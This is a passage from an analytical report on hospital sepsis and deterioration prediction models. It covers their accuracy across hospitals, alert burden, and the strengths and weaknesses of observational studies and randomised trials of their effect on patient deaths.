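| AUC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version clearly improves on the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version also lost very little accuracy when Wong and colleagues excluded scores produced after clinicians placed their first orders, so it depends much less on what clinicians already suspect.

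A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Sensitivity was also below 60% in practice. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues ignored them and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. Counting these patients as missed lowers sensitivity to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

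Staff received alerts from the new version during the test, while the old version ran silently. Orders prompted by those alerts could have made the new version look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch.

A silent test avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. They compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 encounters, using thresholds that balanced misses against false alerts.

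| Definition | Cases | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Based on Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

The number of cases varied more than twofold, although the model and patients were the same. Different definitions could therefore explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021.

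The mix of patients also affects the AUC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Most of them are fairly easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom a ward nurse would care for, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. MetroHealth's AUC of 0.92 may be partly due to the same effect, since half of its encounters lasted about five hours or less.

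The first version of the Epic sepsis model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. This holds for scores from before orders for cultures or antibiotics under Sepsis-3, but the AUC was only 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. In the lactate comparison, a measure of positive predictive value across thresholds rose, which suggests that the comparison covered a different, higher-risk group of patients, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in AUC comes from leakage.

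### Counting patients or counting scores

Most of these figures use one score per patient, but nurses may receive repeated alerts about the same patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

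The first analysis used the model's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The second analysis tested every hour whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

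The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score produces an alert. But they count an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, even though it might help. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual scores, as did Dutta and colleagues. Their models, which were trained locally, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within 4 to 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues also started counting two hours after admission, when many of the alerts had already occurred.

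When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early alerts about patients who later develop sepsis suppress the alerts that would come closer to its onset. Duke's six-hour pause carries the same risk. However, the calculation doesn't account for anything a nurse does after the first alert. If a patient worries the nurse at Duke, she monitors them for the next 24 hours, so she can still be watching them while alerts are paused.

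### Other models and other hospitals

Researchers at Northwell Health in New York pooled independent tests of Epic's tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026). They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) |
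| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) |
| Sepsis model | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) |

Epic's own confidence intervals for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models lay above the pooled results, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and cited the four-system test of its current sepsis model. The reply is fair for sepsis, since the review's search ended in August 2025, before the 2026 tests, but it doesn't help hospitals that still use the first version. Wong and colleagues list several tests in which that version performed poorly, including one at two county emergency departments (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

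The pooled averages also don't reliably predict how a tool will perform at any one hospital, because for every tool, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

Duke's Sepsis Watch model has kept its accuracy better at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. However, high AUCs are easier to achieve in emergency patients, and the model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, which doctors order. Kamran and colleagues' method would show how accurate the model is before doctors act.

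A commercial sepsis model for children did not match its vendor's figures. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments. After the alert went live, 0.34% of children there had sepsis. At that rate, even a model that caught 90% of the children with sepsis and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would be right about roughly 6% of the children it flagged.

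### The surge in alerts during the pandemic

The workload a model creates for clinicians can change suddenly even when nobody changes the model or the threshold. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that total daily sepsis alerts from the first Epic model rose by 43% in early 2020, while hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2).

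One reason for the increase in alerts is that the remaining patients were sicker than those who come in for planned operations. Another may be dataset shift, a change in the patients that makes a model less accurate. The 24-hospital study counted alerts but did not measure their accuracy. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about as well among those with COVID-19 as among those without it. A model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, can stay the same while the model sends far more alerts if patients' scores rise together.

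Nurses at Michigan told the hospital that the alerts had become untenable, and the hospital paused them. A higher threshold could have limited the alerts while still directing staff to the highest-scoring patients. As in the New York capacity simulation, the right threshold depends on how many patients staff can check, so a hospital would need to review it whenever its patients or staffing change.

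### Whether an alert changes care

A model's accuracy on past records limits how many patients its alerts could help but doesn't measure how many they do help, as Dutta and colleagues note about their own silent test. In the paediatric study, although the model fell short of its vendor's figures, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the alert went live. They also received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though chance can't quite be ruled out for that difference. Other changes at the hospitals over those years could have contributed to both improvements.

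In Michigan's 2021 test, 183 patients reached a score of 6 and received antibiotics late. Old records can't show whether a nurse would have answered the alerts for these patients or persuaded a doctor to treat them sooner. They also can't show which patients would have waited longer while staff checked the other 6,788 who were flagged.

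## Outcome studies without random assignment

To learn whether an alert helps patients, researchers need to know how similar patients fare without one. Assigning alerts at random would give the clearest answer, but few health systems have done so. Researchers have instead used comparison patients from hospitals that did not yet have the software, patients treated at the same hospital before it was introduced, or patients whose scores fell just below the alert threshold.

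### Hospitals that start at different times

In a staggered rollout, hospitals adopt an alert one after another, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. A bad flu season affects both groups, so researchers are less likely to mistake its effects for the alert's.

Kaiser Permanente switched on its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals with the highest expected numbers of outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and on when the implementation teams were free. Escobar calculated every patient's score from stored records, including at hospitals that didn't yet have the system, and could then compare 15,487 hospital stays in which a high score led to a response with 28,462 in which an equally high score led to none.

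In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and the trend over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar puts the absolute reduction at 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 flagged stays. The first group also went to intensive care less often and left hospital sooner. Deaths among unflagged patients did not detectably rise.

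Mortality among flagged patients fell at all 19 hospitals, so one or two exceptional sites can't have produced the result. Some of the largest drops came at the hospitals that joined last, where the numbers are small. At one that went live in late November 2018, mortality fell from 23% to 9%, but only 109 flagged stays came after the launch.

The study also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as alive. The maximum follow-up of 3.6 years suggests that follow-up ended when the study did. If so, counting these patients as alive favoured the programme, because they were admitted in the final month, when every hospital had it. Roughly 1,000 of the 15,487 stays would fall in that month, so the distortion is probably small.

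It is harder to explain what staff did differently. Escobar found no clinically significant difference in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often care directives changed. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that doesn't explain why fewer of them died. The records couldn't show exactly when clinicians acted after an alert, so they might not reveal that a doctor had come an hour sooner and given the usual treatment. Escobar concedes that a broad change in hospital culture could also have produced the improvement.

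RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey has clearer evidence that staff changed their behaviour. It refined its use of the Epic Deterioration Index at its flagship hospital, then quickly extended the programme to ten others. Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the programme in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

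The odds of death, meaning the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, fell by 24% before adjustment for differences between patients and by 18% after it. The adjustment therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. HIT Consultant (2026) describes the result as an 18% reduction in mortality. But for patients who start with a 23.1% risk of death, 18% lower odds means a risk of about 19.8%, which is a 14% reduction in risk.

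The extra visits alone probably don't account for a benefit of that size. The programme added about 12 activations per 100 high-risk stays, and the adjusted result implies about three fewer deaths per 100, so about one in four of the added activations would have had to save a life. The alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway, and several other things changed at the same time. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and automatic messages to the teams.

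Becker's Hospital Review also reports that the health system was still finishing its move to Epic's records software when it began validating the index in 2023. A new records system can change how often nurses chart vital signs. If they chart more often, more patients with a brief abnormality will reach the high-risk score, and the death rate among high-risk patients will fall even if nobody's care improves. A rapid rollout also leaves little time when some hospitals have the programme and others don't, so the comparison is close to a simple one of earlier patients with later ones.

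### Patients on either side of the threshold

Regression discontinuity compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Analysts fit one line to outcomes for patients below the threshold and another for those above it. The gap between the lines at the threshold estimates the alert's effect.

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's Epic Deterioration Index reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician. The alert included instructions to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action, but it did not require any particular treatment.

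Of 9,938 patients, about 950 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold of 65. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues found no clear gap at 65 when they ran the same analysis on patients from before the launch and from units without the programme, which makes it less likely that the method itself created the effect.

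The result is fragile, however. Once the analysis extended to patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval included zero. This doesn't refute the finding, because wider windows add less comparable patients, but the effect is barely statistically significant even in the main analysis.

Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad event, whereas the RWJBarnabas programme was meant to work partly by increasing such calls. A nurse and physician who have already met about a patient may treat the problem themselves instead of calling the team. Calls would then fall whether or not the patient was better off. Transfers to intensive care are less ambiguous, but their estimated fall of 7.5 points could have been due to chance.

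Gallo and colleagues estimated that the death rate was only 0.4 points lower with the alert, but the confidence interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. That range includes both a benefit as large as Kaiser Permanente's 3.8 points and a harm of the same size.

### Before and after a launch

The simplest design compares a hospital's patients before and after it switches an alert on. Its weakness is that patients, staff and treatments also change over time. *Escobar* cites earlier research in which mortality across 292 Australian hospitals was already falling when rapid response systems were introduced, and kept falling afterward.

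 Analysts can correct for such a trend only by estimating what would have happened without the alert.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, evaluated COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model that declines to score unfamiliar records. They fitted a statistical model to monthly results from the 705 days before launch, accounting for season, patient numbers, age, illness and COVID-19. They then compared actual results over the next 145 days with the statistical model's projection of what would have happened without COMPOSER.

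| | Before launch | Projected without COMPOSER | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients who died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics given on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

The sepsis bundle is a set of tests and treatments with deadlines. The estimated benefit is the 1.9-percentage-point gap between projected and actual mortality, which Boussina and colleagues equate to 22 additional survivors. More than half of that gap comes from the projection that mortality would rise. A rise was plausible because the months after launch ran from December to April, and sepsis deaths are more common in winter. But the projection was based on only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic.

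The published figures imply that about three septic patients died every four days, both before and after the launch. The death rate fell because the departments recorded more septic patients, 7.9 a day instead of 7.2. Winter may have brought more sepsis, in which case holding deaths steady was an achievement. Alternatively, the alert may have prompted doctors to test and treat some milder cases, which then counted as sepsis and lowered the death rate. But the patients' organ-failure scores and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, which weighs against that second explanation. So does the definition of sepsis, which required at least four days of antibiotics and therefore excluded people whom doctors treated briefly as a precaution.

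The improvement in care also looks small beside the claimed benefit. An increase of five percentage points among 1,152 patients means that about 58 more people received the full bundle, and 22 additional survivors would equal more than a third of that number. Some patients may have benefited from earlier treatment even when it didn't change whether a deadline was met. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although both followed the bundle more often.

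A before-and-after study is stronger when it includes a comparison group that never gets the alert. In a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers subtract the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, classifies the evaluation of CHARTWatch as this kind of analysis. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto used CHARTWatch, a model that predicts patient deterioration, on its general medicine ward but not on its subspecialty wards, which provided 8,470 comparison admissions.

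The University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* reports that non-palliative deaths on the general medicine ward fell from 2.1% of 9,626 patients to 1.6% of 4,023. The 26% is close to the raw relative fall of 24%, so it seems to compare the ward only with its own past. A rough 95% confidence interval for the raw difference runs from about zero to one percentage point.

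The patients may also have been less ill in the later period. Before the launch, 17% of patients became high-risk at some point (1,656 of 9,626), compared with 12% afterwards (482 of 4,023). An alert can't directly prevent the rise in risk that sets it off, so most of this drop probably has another cause, such as a change in who came to the ward. Counting only non-palliative deaths is also a problem, because if an alert leads a doctor to discuss palliative care with a dying patient, the death may be excluded even though the patient didn't live longer, though the conversation may still have been valuable.

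### Quick and slow responses to the same alert

In the main TREWS comparison, Adams and colleagues (2022) grouped septic patients at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals by whether a clinician promptly confirmed the alert. Prompt confirmation was associated with fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter stays, according to Boussina and colleagues. Because every patient had an alert, this design can show whether patients do better when someone responds quickly, but not how they would have done without an alert.

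Comparing patients by how quickly clinicians responded also makes it hard to separate the effect of a quick response from that of an easy case. Suppose 100 patients have clear signs of sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and another 100 have unclear signs and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the clear cases and 40 of the unclear ones, and speed makes no difference to survival. Of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation, 16 die (13%). Of the other 80, 14 die (18%). Prompt confirmation appears to save lives, but the death rates differ only because more of the promptly confirmed patients were at low risk.

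Henry and colleagues found that clinicians at the TREWS hospitals dismissed more alerts at night and in unclear cases, and responded more slowly when alerts were frequent. Prompt responses may therefore be more common on calmer shifts, when patients would get better care in other ways too. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* adds that the system sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so many of these patients already had signs that clinicians could see. Adjusting for severity helps, but charts seldom record how busy the staff were or how obvious the diagnosis looked.

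The bias could also make the comparison understate the benefit of speed. If the clearest cases are the sickest, patients with prompt confirmation start with a higher risk of death.

Boussina and colleagues face the same problem in explaining how COMPOSER might have saved lives. Nurses could answer its alert with "will notify MD immediately" or "no infection suspected", among other options. Their statistical model predicted that a typical 80-year-old man would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose the first answer and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse chose the second. Notifying the doctor may explain some of that difference. But nurses presumably chose the first answer for patients who looked infected, and doctors would have treated those patients sooner anyway.

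### What happened after each alert

The programmes differed at least as much in their response as in their software.

| Programme | Who received the alert | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses | They screened the chart, then called a response nurse, who assessed the patient and contacted the physician |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | The team assessed the patient |
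| Stanford | Patient's nurse and physician | They met and completed a checklist |
| COMPOSER, San Diego | Emergency nurse who opened the chart | The nurse decided whether to tell the doctor |
| CHARTWatch, Toronto | Doctors and nurses | Senior staff assessed the patient, and nurses checked every one to two hours |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Physician or other senior clinician | The clinician recorded whether the patient had sepsis |

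Unlike Kaiser Permanente, San Diego gave the screening to nurses who were already with the patients. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts per month, and nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without choosing an answer. RWJBarnabas adjusted its oversensitive alerts, then sent them to the response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending physician. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a red alert at RWJBarnabas began at a score of 60, slightly below Stanford's threshold.

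In the pilot described earlier, the same Epic index was displayed as coloured icons, with no messages sent, and patients were not treated sooner. Staff in that unit had typically acted before the alert anyway, so the result doesn't show that the index works only when it is used to summon a team.

### Whether the response matters more than the model

Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the RWJBarnabas study, attributes the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm", not the algorithm. Several findings support him. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores in 362,926 patient encounters and found that the simple NEWS score identified deterioration better than the Epic index. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was one hour with the Epic index and eight hours with NEWS. If the model's accuracy determined the benefit, a programme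 built on the Epic index should have had difficulty matching the benefit of Kaiser Permanente's.

Deaths can also fall after a hospital introduces automated alerts that don't use a learned model. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital before and after the hospital began automatically sending abnormal vital signs to its rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%), a relative reduction of about 20%, slightly larger than Kaiser Permanente's.

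By contrast, Escobar cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated version of NEWS did not change deaths or intensive care admissions. Ward nurses largely ignored the score, and clinicians were frustrated by the number of alerts. A similar kind of score was associated with fewer deaths where it triggered a team response.

A response team doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* cites a Cochrane review that found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early warning scores with rapid response systems. The paper suggests that older scores may partly explain this, because they produce too many false alerts and still miss patients. A team that spends its time on false alerts will reach fewer of the patients it could help, as the capacity models predict.

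None of these programmes isolated the model's contribution. Kaiser Permanente's programme included staff training and standard procedures for treatment and palliative care, as well as dedicated response nurses. RWJBarnabas combined its alerts with education and direct messages to response teams. Stanford introduced a checklist and meeting along with its alert. To separate the model's effect from that of the response, a health system could give some hospitals the new response with their existing scores, and others the same response with the new model. Escobar lists the relative contributions of the model and the response as a question for future research.

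The size of the reported benefits is another reason for caution. Relative reductions in deaths were 16% at Kaiser Permanente, about 14% at RWJBarnabas and 17% in San Diego. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14% for patients flagged by a sepsis alert in London hospitals. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% reduction. These systems used different models, detected different conditions and alerted different people.

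Perhaps getting a clinician to the bedside sooner helps by about this much, whatever prompts the visit. But the studies share weaknesses that could produce similar results without any benefit. Hospitals tend to introduce alerts while they are improving care in other ways, and they have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Even if Kaiser Permanente's result is entirely real, it came from a programme with remote reviewers and dedicated response nurses, so a hospital that buys only the software has little reason to expect the same reduction in deaths.

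## Randomised trials of alerts

Randomising which patients have an alert means the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. This removes most of the problems of comparing earlier patients with later ones, or quick responses with slow ones, but researchers still have to choose what to randomise. If they randomise patients, the same nurse looks after patients with and without alerts, and what she learns from one may change how she treats another. If they randomise wards, patients move between wards with and without alerts, and a trial with tens of thousands of patients may have only a few dozen wards to compare. In both designs, answering alerts may take staff time away from patients in the group without them.

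### CONCERN and its correction

CONCERN, the system that infers nurses' worry from their charting, has the largest reported effect on deaths of any alert tested in a large trial. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). Each health system ran the trial for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. Nurses and doctors on only half of the units saw CONCERN's green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name.

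Staff received training, pocket cards and posters, according to the supplement to the final paper, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025). But they did not have to act on a red icon, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

The table shows the results as first published. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and a ratio below 1 means fewer events with CONCERN.

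| First event | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Without (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

NEJM Journal Watch converts the difference in deaths into one death avoided for every 250 patients.

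*Nature Medicine* published a correction to the trial in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio for length of stay as 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), compared with 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) in the preprint. For an average stay of about seven days, that is a reduction of roughly 7 hours instead of 15. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, which announced the original results, reported a reduction of more than half a day.

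Yin and colleagues still describe the risk of death as lower with CONCERN, but they don't restate the size of the reduction. The 0.64 in the table predates the correction and is best treated as provisional. The corrected interval for length of stay is more than twice as wide as the original. If the interval for deaths widened in the same proportion around the same estimate, it would run from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the trial would no longer clearly show a benefit. The correction may not have changed the result for deaths in that way, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on the original interval.

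How the trial counted deaths matters at least as much. Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first bad event, so the 181 and 265 deaths include only patients who had no earlier sepsis, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care. If a red icon led a doctor to move a patient to intensive care and the patient died there two days later, they would count the transfer but not the death. Without the icon, the same patient might have died on the ward and been counted as a death.

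The adjusted ratios imply roughly 100 fewer deaths with CONCERN and roughly 100 more transfers. Some of the apparent benefit could come from extra transferred patients who died later. This is very unlikely to explain all of it, because every one of those patients would have had to die, and most patients who go to intensive care survive. A count of all deaths in hospital, including those after transfer, would show whether CONCERN reduced deaths overall.

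The trial also left out patients who had an order against resuscitation, or for comfort care only, before any of these events. As in the CHARTWatch evaluation, an alert that prompts a conversation about such care could therefore remove a death from the count without preventing it. By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the group without CONCERN, which probably explains part of the unadjusted gap in deaths, but the adjusted ratio accounts for intensive care.

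A real effect is still plausible. Nurses elsewhere have described using an alert to persuade a doctor to come, and CONCERN shows doctors nurses' worries that they might otherwise not hear about. But a 36% reduction is about twice what Kaiser Permanente or San Diego reported, and Kaiser had dedicated staff to answer its alerts. It would be surprising if CONCERN's icon, which nobody had to act on, had a so much larger effect.

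### SCREEN and the effect of adjustment

SCREEN tested a much simpler alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The software applied qSOFA and sent an alert if a patient met at least two of its three criteria (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to acknowledge it, document their assessment and consider treatment. Wards began receiving alerts in turn, and the same software ran silently on each ward until then.

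In this stepped-wedge trial, groups of wards switched the alert on in random order until every ward had it. Two of the 45 wards dropped out after randomisation. According to Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients with the alert died in hospital within 90 days (3.2%), compared with 961 of 30,613 without it (3.1%). Yet after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

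Both results can be right because most patients without the alert came early in the trial and most patients with it came later. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the later patients arrived during the pandemic. In the invented example below, the alert cuts the risk of death by a fifth in each period, but the risk is higher for everyone in the second period.

| | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
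|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no alert | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 |
| Early, alert | 2,000 | 2.0% | 40 |
| Late, no alert | 2,000 | 3.5% | 70 |
| Late, alert | 8,000 | 2.8% | 224 |

In total, 270 of 10,000 patients die without the alert and 264 of 10,000 die with it. The crude rates are almost the same because the alert group contains more patients from the late period, who are at higher risk. Comparing patients within each period shows the 20% reduction.

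The records from SCREEN partly support this account. Among patients with the alert, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission and 22.7% had weakened immune systems, compared with 5.2% and 15.8% of those without it. But a smaller share of the alert group met the qSOFA rule (14.6%, against 17.6% of the others). If the later patients were sicker, more of them should have met the rule, because the alert, as with CHARTWatch, can't have prevented what set it off. The rate may have been lower because nurses charted breathing or mental state differently once their entries could trigger a pop-up.

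The adjusted result therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounts for changes in risk during the pandemic. The simplest models assume that risk rose and fell by the same proportion on every ward. That is doubtful here, because the hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units during surges, and the researchers dropped those periods from the analysis. They had planned to adjust for time and ward before they saw the results, so they did not search for a model that showed a benefit. But a different reasonable model could have given a noticeably different result.

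Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of flagged patients, and 14.4% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients whose alerts were silent. Early lactate testing rose from 10.3% to 14.2%. This means about 330 more patients received early fluids and 170 more had an early lactate test. The adjusted result implies about 140 fewer deaths, which is a lot to expect from changes of that size. New antibiotics during the ward stay also rose from 72% to 81%, so the 12-hour figures don't capture every change in treatment.

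SCREEN also found possible harms. These results are adjusted in the same way as the deaths.

| | With alert | Without | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| Emergency calls for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
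| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

*C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, so an increase fits with heavier prescribing. The emergency calls are harder to interpret, because staff who have just had sepsis training may call sooner for a patient whose heart hasn't stopped. Yin and colleagues therefore do not count such calls as confirmed arrests. The rise in dialysis has no obvious explanation. Patients saved by the alert may have lived long enough to need dialysis, or the adjustment may have failed to remove the effect of a sicker population. If the adjustment failed, the estimated reduction in deaths may also be too small.

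Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* interprets the harms as overtreatment and calls the benefit minuscule, partly because it reports a crude reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one death avoided per 1,000 patients. The crude death rate was actually slightly higher with the alert, and the adjusted result corresponds to one death avoided per 206 patients. The article's objection to the outcome measure is better. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as alive.

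SCREEN assigned each patient to the group of their first ward, even if they later moved to a ward where the alert was on. Staff acknowledged alerts for about 12% of flagged patients in the comparison group, and this mixing would make the alert look less effective than it was.

### A warning from an electrocardiogram

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that reads a single electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the alert group received a report on each tracing, and a warning message if the model classified the patient as high risk.

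Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death avoided for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes no effect. Unlike in SCREEN, the crude death rates differed between the groups.

Two findings within the trial support a real effect. The reduction was concentrated in patients with high-risk tracings (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), and an alert can help only patients who trigger it. These patients also received more intensive care when their physicians had the warning.

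One of the secondary results is too large to accept without caution. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, against 2.4% in the comparison group, a reduction of more than 90%. Few cardiology treatments achieve a reduction that large, and a message about risk is even less likely to. The interval for the hazard ratio is wide, from 0.01 to 0.56, because the estimate is based on few deaths. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully know how the alert reduced mortality.

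This alert also places different demands on staff from those of a ward system that recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. Someone has already ordered the electrocardiogram, and the warning arrives with a result that a physician has reason to look at.

### The Stanford sepsis alert

A sepsis alert at Stanford made no detectable difference in a randomised trial of 1,123 ward patients between November 2014 and March 2015 (Downing et al., 2019, *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*). All patients had usual care, and for one group the record system also produced an alert when a patient met modified criteria for severe sepsis.

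Doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35% of patients in the alert group and 37% of the others. The alert also made no significant difference to deaths within 30 days, transfers to intensive care, long stays or the share of patients who received the recommended volume of fluid.

With about 560 patients in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in antibiotic orders runs from 8 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement in prescribing, but it was far too small to rule out a worthwhile reduction in deaths. The antibiotic result is still discouraging, because the alert is supposed to work by speeding up treatment.

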